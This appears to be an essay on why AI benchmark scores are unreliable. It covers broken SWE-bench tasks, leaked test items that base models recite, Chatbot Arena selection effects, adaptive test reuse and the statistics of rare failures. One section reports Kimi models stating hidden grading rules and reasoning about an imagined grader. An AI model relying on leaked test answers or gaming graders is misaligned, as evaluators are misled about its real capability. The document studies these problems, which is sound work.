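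The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the results. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and examined the code before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers looked at each task, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

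Most faults make scores too low, because the tests require something the task doesn't specify. But some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks.

A score of 80.3% means the top model passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers left only 482 unmarked. The model must therefore have passed at least 105 of the tasks they called broken. Weak tests probably account for only some of these passes, which suggests that not all the other faulty tasks were impossible. In the remaining cases, the model may have guessed the missing requirement or learned it in training, or the engineers may have been too strict.

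Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates this second reversal to July 2026, five months after the first. He notes that OpenAI published neither audit's labels for individual tasks, so other researchers can't recalculate old scores on the sound tasks alone. Datacurve had already reported in May that SWE-Bench Pro graded about a third of attempts incorrectly, according to Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026). Datacurve was launching its rival DeepSWE at the time, but OpenAI's audit is consistent with its report.

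### Noise from the machines that run the test

Even a sound coding task can give different results on different computers, because agents install software and run programs as they work. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and changed only the computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limits than with the benchmark's recommended resources strictly enforced.

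Crashes are part of the explanation. Under the strict limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% without limits. But raising the limits to three times the recommended level removed most of the crashes and barely changed the score, since most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, agents could use approaches that were impossible before. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard tools, which used up all the memory under tight limits. Other models wrote the necessary mathematics themselves and needed much less memory. Which models score higher therefore depends partly on how much memory the tester provides.

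The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory changed scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

Repeating a test on the same setup also changes the score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even when they turned off random sampling.

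Technical problems can also change which tasks count. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A model that passes 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how it does on the 23 missing tasks.

### Base models that recite the test

OpenAI had to question chatbots to find out what they remembered, but auditors can often find this out from a base model by letting it keep writing. A base model has learned to continue text but has not had the later training that turns it into a chatbot. To test one, researchers show it a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model continues with an answer. Unless something stops it, it then writes more questions and answers in the same style.

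*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* audited four public base models on 20 benchmarks in November 2026. The researchers removed the usual stopping rules and compared the extra questions each model generated with the rest of the benchmark's test set. They excluded the current question and the solved examples from the comparison because the model had been shown those.

Under their strict rule, an item counts as leaked only if the model writes, in one piece, the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. Differences in capitalization and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase doesn't count. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just a different program that works. The table shows the share of items each model reproduced on some of the benchmarks.

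| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

So many exact matches are hard to explain unless the model trained on the items. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, also wrote items in the order of the test file. After one OpenBookQA question, it continued with the next 15 in the file and reproduced 14 of them exactly. All these benchmarks are public, so copies could have entered the training data with other material from the web, and the matches don't show that anyone included the tests on purpose.

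WinoGrande is an exception. All four models reproduced between 12% and 15% of its items, but the researchers don't count these matches as evidence of leakage, because the questions come in pairs that differ by one word and a model given one can often produce the other.

Finding no matches doesn't prove that a model never trained on the test items, as the researchers acknowledge. The strict rule requires the solution to match as well as the question, so it can miss leaks in HumanEval+, which uses the same questions as HumanEval but has many different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, yet only 6.1% of them counted as leaked because the solutions usually didn't match. A model may also have learned from a test item without being able to recite it, or have trained on a reworded copy.

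### What the adjusted score measures

The researchers then recalculated each model's score with every leaked item marked wrong, and called the result the Anti-Hack score. The table gives averages over the 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original score | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |

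ERNIE falls from first place to last on the adjusted score. But the adjusted score gives no credit for leaked questions, and a model might have answered some of them correctly without having seen them. The score is therefore a lower bound on how well the model would have done without the leaks, but only if the audit found all of them, because any leaked questions it missed still get full credit.

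ERNIE's published scores imply that it got about 76% of the leaked GPQA-Main questions right but only 50% of the others, which is close to what DeepSeek and MiMo scored on the whole test. On GSM8K, however, ERNIE got about 86% of the unleaked problems right, slightly more than Hy3-preview, the best of the other three models, scored overall.

The same calculation for all 20 benchmarks gives ERNIE an average of about 84%, which would still put it first. This is probably too high, because the remaining items include leaked items that the strict rule missed, such as most of HumanEval+. Only six items remain on HumanEval. ERNIE may therefore be the best or the worst of the four models, depending on what one assumes about the leaked items. The audit shows that ERNIE's original score is unreliable but can't establish a reliable one.

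### Hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Coding agents don't usually recite test items, but the reasoning they sometimes write out can contain details from hidden tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a report in which Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that, in 23.3% of attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the rules, K3.1 Pro still applied the old rule.

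*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0. K3.1 Pro stated a hidden rule while working on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), and K3 on 1 (1.6%). If the two models were equally likely to do this, a split as uneven as 9 to 1 would occur about 2% of the time. The researchers also wrote the opening of each model's reasoning to get it to list its instructions. K3.1 Pro then stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 on 6.

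Another language model classified rules as hidden or not, based on whether the rule matched the hidden tests and whether the tested model could have found it in the task or in a tool's output. Mistakes on two or three tasks would noticeably change the 14.3% figure. Mistakes that were equally common for both tested models wouldn't explain the difference between them, but the judging model could make more mistakes when a tested model writes more about possible rules.

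Some matches could be good guesses. In a task that asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Harmony textbooks give typical ranges for the four voices, so the model might have known plausible ones. Another match is harder to explain as a guess. In a task about measuring radioactivity in food, the model considered an extra correction that seemed physically reasonable, but decided that its instructions prohibited it. The instructions contained no such rule, and the result passed the hidden test.

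LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes K3, the older model, constantly referring to a "grader", even when none existed, and trying to work out what the test's author wanted. That supports the guessing explanation in general. But K3 rarely stated the hidden rules in the comparison, so referring to graders is not enough to produce the matches. K3.1 Pro's later training probably exposed it to the tests or to text derived from them. According to Maier (2026), Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It is unclear how much of that score depends on the hidden rules, because the model might have solved some of the affected tasks without them.

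### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions to leak. Anyone can enter a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between the models' scores s:

P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/400)).

A 100-point lead therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

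*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. A company that keeps the version with the highest score will tend to pick one whose score is partly due to luck.

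Researchers submitted the same small model twice to a public leaderboard under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was within normal uncertainty. This is true, since each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose the higher of two scores benefits from this noise. One pair of scores also can't show how large the benefit usually is.

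Estimates of the benefit differ widely. Based on simulations, Singh and colleagues report in one place a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, and in another a gain of about 100 points from testing 10. The operators object in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. Their own simulation, with identical versions, showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and they expect even this to disappear as new votes come in.

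The operators also distinguish between choosing a lucky version and choosing a better one. They argue that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a developer find its best model. That seems right if the public then gets the same model, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that it would. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained that in their first reply the operators ignored the incentive to submit dozens of versions and hide the results of all but one. The hidden results would also help people judge how reliably a company builds good models.

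Private testing also gives developers more of the users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. The operators replied that open models accounted for 40.9%, not the 8.8% that Singh and colleagues reported. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, since the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the models with downloadable weights brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%.

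Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data to measure how much the data helped. When it made up 70% of the training mix, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved much less on other tasks, as one would expect from training aimed at a particular test. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would gain as much on the real leaderboard.

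Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena has its own reputation to protect. But much of the evidence doesn't depend on trusting either side. LMArena agreed that companies could test several versions and said that any developer could do so. Singh and colleagues want it to publish every score and allow no more than about three private versions at a time. Under LMArena's weaker plan, if a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, the published score will be marked "provisional" until the released model has received 2,000 new votes. This should reduce the effect of luck, but the other versions' scores would remain hidden.

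### What the remedies leave open

Keeping test items private makes them much less likely to enter training data through the web. OpenAI favours this approach, and had experts write the tasks for its GDPval benchmark privately. But outsiders could dispute SWE-bench's faulty tests only because they could read them. As a contrasting example, Ganhotra cites the benchmark Expert-SWE (Internal), on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without disclosing how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Private items also become less private with use, because a tester who runs a closed model through its developer's own service has to send the developer every question.

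New test items avoid contamination from training data for a while. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems by date, so testers can use those published after a model's training ended. But each batch may be easier or harder than the last, and may contain faults that nobody has had time to find. Chatbot Arena gets new questions every day, but this didn't prevent developers from choosing among model versions or training on similar questions.

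Terminal-Bench is maintained like software to keep it usable. Version 4.0 corrected 19 tasks and removed 8, including 2 whose solutions were public. Testers must rerun the models when the first part of the version number changes, but only need to regrade the old answers when the second part changes. This makes it clear which scores are comparable, but repeating the tests is expensive. Trends can still be misleading, because removing a task that every model solves lowers all the scores.

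Ganhotra would require every leaderboard to publish an audit trail covering what reviewers removed, which unstated details the tests require, how its makers checked for leaks, and how models score on any cleaner subset. This would have let other researchers use OpenAI's two audits. But an audit trail wouldn't guarantee a sound test. OpenAI published the developers' labels for SWE-bench Verified in 2024, yet the benchmark still contained about 82 faulty tasks that three reviewers each had checked and passed. A list of unstated requirements could also get into training data and help models pass the faulty tests.

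Adjusted scores create a bad incentive. If leaderboards marked every recited item wrong, a developer could improve its ranking by teaching a model not to recite, or by training on paraphrases, without removing any test items from the training data. Testers can partly avoid this by using altered variants, as in MaxxBench, but then they have to work out whether a lower score comes from memorisation of the originals or from the added difficulty of the variants.

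Scoring each task by the share of tests passed, rather than as pass or fail, would help with some faulty tests but not all. A model that fixed the one bug described in the three-bug task would get some credit instead of none, though it would deserve full credit. A model that chose a different name for get_annotation would still get nothing, because its code crashes before any test runs. Human reviewers, like those used in GDPval, could recognise both solutions as correct, but OpenAI describes human review as resource-intensive, and reviewers don't always agree. Most reviewers would also give full credit to a memorised solution.

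Partial credit can also hide serious faults. The invented multiplier fails on 47 of the 64 powers of two, yet it would score above 99.99% on a test made up of those powers and a million random pairs. It would fail the same test if every answer had to be correct.

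## What repeated use does to a test

Keeping a test private stops people from training on its items, but the published scores can still reveal the answers. Suppose a contest has 10,000 secret yes-or-no items, and contestants see only their total score. A contestant who changes one answer and resubmits will see the score rise or fall by one item, which reveals the right answer to that item. After 10,001 submissions, the contestant can know the whole answer key without reading the questions.

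A developer who keeps the changes that raise a model's test score and drops the ones that lower it gradually fits the model to the test, often without intending to. Some of the changes kept make the model better in general, but others only suit these particular test items. Researchers call this adaptive reuse, because each new model depends on the scores of earlier ones. The model is then no longer independent of the test items, so the measured error may be too low even if no item has leaked.

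### How fast the error can grow

Reuse does little harm if developers choose all their models before they see any scores. For k such models and n items, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound:

P(at least one measured error is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

To keep this probability at 5%, ε must be √(ln(40k) / 2n). With 10,000 items, ε is 2.2 percentage points for 400 models and only 3.0 points for a million.

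The bound no longer applies when developers choose a model in light of earlier scores. The error can then grow like √(k / n), which is much faster. The standard example requires no knowledge of the subject. On a test with 10,000 yes-or-no items, a contestant can do the following:

1. Fill in 400 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every answer, and submit them all.
2. Flip every answer on each sheet that scored below half, so that it now scores above half.
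3. For each item, take the majority vote of the 400 sheets, and submit the result.

A random sheet's score has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the 400 sheets average about 50.4% after those scoring below 50% are flipped. Each item therefore gets about 201.6 correct votes out of 400 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the majority is right about 56% of the time. When the number of sheets, k, is much smaller than the number of items, n, the gain over guessing is about √(k / n) / π, or 6.4 points here. On new items the same procedure would score 50%, because the answers are coin tosses.

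The luckiest of the 400 sheets would score about 51.5% on its own. The vote does better because it uses a little information from every score, not just the highest.

Blum and Hardt simulated a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring sheets instead of flipping them. Their contest had 12,000 answers, and 4,000 of them determined the public score. The public score improved steadily with more submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed at the level of guessing. Rounding the scores stops the attack only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n for n items, which is one percentage point for 10,000 items. Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, rounded scores to the fifth decimal place.

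Tests with more answer options are harder to exploit. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right answer to a yes-or-no item but rules out only one option in an item with 1,000. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that after k submissions to a test of n items with m options each, the error from reuse is at most about the larger of √(k / mn) and k / n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 400 submissions and 10,000 items, going from two options to 1,000 lowers this bound from about 0.14 to 0.04.

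### Publishing less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it is a clear improvement. The organiser sets a margin η, such as one point. If a submission beats the contestant's best published score by more than η, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the contestant sees the old best score again. This spoils the coin-tossing attack, because most of the 400 sheets produce no new information.

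The proof works by counting what a contestant can learn. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by η at most about 1/η times, so a list of the submissions that set a new best, with their scores, contains everything the organiser has revealed. The number of possible lists is limited, and a given strategy determines a single next model from each. The models the contestant might ever submit are therefore a collection fixed in advance, and the first bound applies to it. With a well-chosen margin, the published best score is off by at most about (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), whatever the contestant's strategy.

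This guarantee is weak for a test of ordinary size. With 10,000 items and 400 submissions, the inequality in the proof limits the error to no more than about 16 points at 95% confidence, which is larger than the 6 points the coin-tossing attack gained with every score published. The guarantee is more useful when there are many submissions. With a million, the limit rises only to about 19 points, whereas a million exact scores would be far more than enough to reveal every answer.

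Halving the Ladder's guaranteed error takes about eight times as many items. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, lowered this to just under six times by adding randomness to the method. Contestants with several accounts are a bigger practical problem, since *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

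The Ladder did better in experiments than its guarantee suggests. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin by requiring an improvement of at least one standard error. Under their attack, its published score was off by no more than chance would explain. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on judging photographs, and the ranking hardly changed. That contest had little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder would not have distorted a ranking that was already reliable.

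Some analysts want feedback on every idea, including the ones that don't set a record. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues designed a reusable holdout, or hidden test set, for them in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their procedure, Thresholdout, compares a model's scores on the training data and the holdout. If the two scores are close, the analyst learns only that they are close; otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout score with random noise added.

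The noise comes from differential privacy, a method of answering questions about a database so that the answers hardly depend on any single record. If no single test item has much effect on the feedback, an analyst can't use the feedback to fit a model to particular items. With n test items, Thresholdout can answer exponentially many questions in n, as long as the analyst's models overfit no more than about n² times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats the n² cap as the method's main limitation.

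Thresholdout is only useful if the training data resembles the test, and for language models it often doesn't. Wang and Heckel point out that AIME, a mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, has no official training set. MMLU has one, but it is mostly reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge.

### Rebuilding old test sets

Most benchmarks have never had protections like these. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets to find out how much of the progress was real. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested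 dozens of published models.

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

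Every model did worse on the new images, but the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues divide the rise in error into three parts:

rise in error = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling gap.

The adaptivity gap is how much reuse inflated the old score. The distribution gap is how much the score drops because the new set contains harder kinds of images, and the sampling gap is the difference due to chance in which images were drawn. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about one point.

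Later models lost less accuracy on the new test than earlier ones did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reuse were the main cause, since their developers had had more time to tune them to the old test. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy was about 1.69 times the old one minus 72.7 points, and on ImageNet it was 1.11 times the old one minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test went with a gain of more than a point on the new one.

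Recht and colleagues found better evidence for the distribution gap. For ImageNet, crowdworkers had picked the images that belonged to a given category from grids of candidates. When the new test set matched the original in how often workers picked its images, models lost an average of 11.8 points. When the researchers required at least 70% of workers to have picked each image, the loss was 3.2 points. With the most frequently picked images, models gained 2.1 points. The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets, so a seemingly minor choice among correctly labeled images moved scores by about 14 points.

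Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would affect neither the ranking nor the slope. To rule this out, researchers need new items from exactly the same source as the old ones.

Kaggle contests come close to providing this. Kaggle usually splits the hidden answers at random, uses one part for the public leaderboard, and keeps the rest for the final ranking. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends this kind of safeguard because contestants can work out answers from the scores. If reuse inflated all the public scores equally, they would be better than the final ones. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

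Kaggle contests, though, usually last months rather than ten years. Contestants also know that the final ranking depends on other items, so they have good reason not to tune too closely to the public score. Neither study rules out some harm from reuse, but together they make it unlikely that reuse caused most of the 11-point drop on ImageNet.

### Why reuse did so little damage

The coin-tossing attack uses only test scores. Developers also have training data and some idea of what should work, and most of them are trying to build a better model. This probably explains part of the difference between the bound and what happened in practice, but researchers have also suggested more specific reasons.

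Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers follow the Ladder without knowing it. If researchers only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore it otherwise, they learn little about the test items. This can't be the full explanation, because researchers also commonly tuned a model's settings directly on the test set.

Another possibility is that the models were too similar for their number to matter much. Developers trained them by similar methods on the same images, and models that make the same mistakes give little new information about the test's answers. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) develops this explanation. Recht and colleagues noticed that many CIFAR-10 models shared errors, but found little reason to prefer this explanation to the Ladder.

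Similarity between models would also help explain why rankings are so stable. If two models each have about 75% accuracy on 10,000 items and their mistakes are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.61 points. If one is right and the other wrong on only 500 items, it is 0.22 points. The shared mistakes cancel out in the comparison, so the test measures the difference between the models more precisely than it measures either model's accuracy.

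The number of answer options is a less convincing general explanation. CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, compared with ImageNet's 1,000, and researchers had probably done more tuning on it, but it showed no more sign of overfitting than ImageNet did. Researchers also found no sign of overfitting when they made a new test set for MNIST, another dataset with ten categories.

### Rankings for image models

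In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks because rankings, unlike accuracies, carry over to other datasets. Besides the rebuilt test sets, he cites ImageNot, a dataset made from noisy web data to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When researchers trained the main ImageNet designs from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is strong evidence about designs, but because the models were retrained, someone who downloads a finished model can't assume it will keep its rank on very different images.

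Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the ranking holds. Suppose that each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and that the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

With σ = 1, raising μ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the accuracy of a classifier with s = 1 from 76% to 64%, and that of one with s = 2 from 92% to 86%. The better classifier stays ahead and loses less accuracy, as on the rebuilt CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues present this model as an illustration and do not claim that it gives the true cause of the drop.

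The illustration works only if there is one kind of skill. The invented multiplier fails when its first factor is a multiple of 131,072, while a rival could fail on one pair in a thousand regardless of the factors. On a million random pairs, the first makes about 8 errors and the rival about 1,000, and almost every new set of random pairs will give the same ranking. But for a program that always passes a whole number of mebibytes, expressed in bytes, as the first factor, the first multiplier is always wrong and the rival is right 99.9% of the time.

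### Rankings for language models

Hardt doubts that the stability of the ImageNet years extends to language models. One problem is that some models have had more practice than others at a given kind of test. Another is that developers often combine many tasks into one ranking, where including weak models can change which model comes first.

Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats B on two tasks and B beats A on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now two weaker models join. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A drops from second to fourth on that task, its average rank becomes 2.0, and B takes the lead even though neither A nor B has changed. Averaging accuracies instead of ranks would avoid this problem, but the result would then depend on how widely scores vary on each task.

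Equal practice seems to help with the first of Hardt's problems. When Wang and Heckel tested language models without practice, the models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics questions, were quite different. After every model had practised on the benchmark's questions, the two rankings agreed much better. The rankings on GSM8K and a close variant already agreed, and they still did after practice. This supports Hardt's view that a ranking can be meaningful once familiarity is accounted for, at least among related tests of one subject. Published leaderboards rarely include this step.

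Even the layout of the questions can change a ranking. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a few solved MMLU questions before each new one and varied only the character that separated the solved questions. Across 30 characters, the accuracy of three small models from 2024 varied by 18 to 29 points, and the researchers could put any model first by choosing the right character. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Its average was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the lowest score was an outlier. Newer models may be less sensitive, but testers who compare scores from different teams should check that the teams used the same format.

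A single ranking can also hide disagreements between groups of users. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reports that preferences between models were more one-sided within particular languages and tasks than in groups formed at random or by hour. A Portuguese speaker who wants help with creative writing may therefore need a different ranking from the overall one.

Single scores can also shift with a benchmark's mix of topics. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and removed questions from overrepresented topics. Accuracy changed little on BoolQ, a reading test, but often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, a medical one. The ranking would stay the same if all models shifted equally, so this is stronger evidence against treating scores as measurements than against rankings.

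Hardt's argument therefore holds for language models only under narrow conditions. A ranking on one kind of task is fairly trustworthy if all the models had equal training on that task and were tested with the same question format, and if no test items have leaked.

Many published comparisons don't even provide a common ranking. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, describe how companies now announce results mainly in press releases and blog posts, and choose which benchmarks to highlight. A company that has tried many versions in private, as some did on Chatbot Arena, can also choose which version to report. With ImageNet, researchers mostly trained on the same images and reported accuracy on the same test, so readers could at least rank their models.

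## What a finite sample can certify

Even if a developer tests one finished model once, on new items drawn at random, with correct answer keys, and publishes the result whatever it is, the score still depends partly on which items were drawn. Statisticians can calculate a bound on this effect of chance. A few thousand tests are enough for a useful bound on ordinary error rates, but very rare failures require more tests than anyone can run.

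### The margin of error on a score

Let R be the model's true error rate on the test distribution and R̂ its measured error on m random tests. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two are more than t apart:

P(|R̂ − R| > t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mt²).

The proof has three steps:

1. For any positive number λ, the measured error is too high by at least t exactly when exp(λm(R̂ − R)) is at least exp(λmt). A positive quantity reaches a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level. The chance is therefore at most exp(−λmt) times the average of exp(λm(R̂ − R)).
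2. Because the tests are independent, this average is a product of m equal factors, one for each test. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8).
3. The chance is therefore at most exp(−λmt + λ²m/8). This is smallest when λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2mt²). Measured errors that are too low have the same bound, which accounts for the 2 in front.

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a margin of about 1.36/√m. That is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 tests and 1.4 points for 10,000. A margin of a tenth of a point takes about 1.8 million tests, since halving the margin takes four times as many. (For several models on one test, the bound in the previous section multiplies this one by the number of models.)

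The inequality holds for any model, so it must allow for one that is wrong half the time, whose scores vary the most. It is therefore much too pessimistic for a model that is almost never wrong.

### When a model passes every test

If a model's true failure rate is p, it passes m random tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−pm). When p is 3/m, this bound is exp(−3), or just under 5%. After m tests without a failure, a tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/m. For 10,000 such tests the limit is 0.03%, about 45 times smaller than Hoeffding's margin.

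The 95% means that a tester who always uses this rule will state a limit that is too low at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular model meets the limit, which also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

The invented multiplier fails on one random pair in 131,072, or about 0.00076%. The table shows how likely it is to pass a random test of a given size, and what a tester could conclude from a pass.

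| Random tests | Chance that all pass | 95% limit if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 47% | 0.003% |
| 393,000 | 5% | 0.0008% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.0003% |

If a fault affects about 1 in 131,000 inputs, 10,000 random tests miss it about 93% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it requires about 393,000 tests. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, which is correct but about 39 times the true rate.

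Measuring the failure rate takes far more tests than catching one failure. To estimate it to within 20% with 95% confidence, the tester has to see about 96 failures, which takes around 12.6 million random pairs. If one of m tests fails, the tester can still bound the rate, but the 95% limit rises from about 3/m to about 4.7/m. If the developer then repairs the model, the tester can't simply add the earlier passes to the new ones, because the repaired model is a different program.

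### Failures too rare to wait for

Engineers faced this problem long before learned models became common. A usual target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule above, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of operation without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

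Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods can't establish the low failure rates that life-critical software requires. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, don't avoid the need for excessive testing.

Another idea is to have separate teams write two versions of a program, so that disaster occurs only if both fail together. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Testers can check each version by running it for about 300,000 hours without a failure. But the calculation depends on independence, and confirming directly that the versions almost never fail together would take as long as testing the pair against the original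 target. There is little reason to expect independence from learned models, since models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), considered whether combining testing, models of a system's structure and evidence of good engineering practice could validate higher dependability than any of them could alone. They concluded that combining them helps, but not enough for the most demanding targets.

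Kalra and Paddock did the calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The table shows how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three claims about their own rates, and how long this would take 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries |
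|---|---|---|
| At most the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

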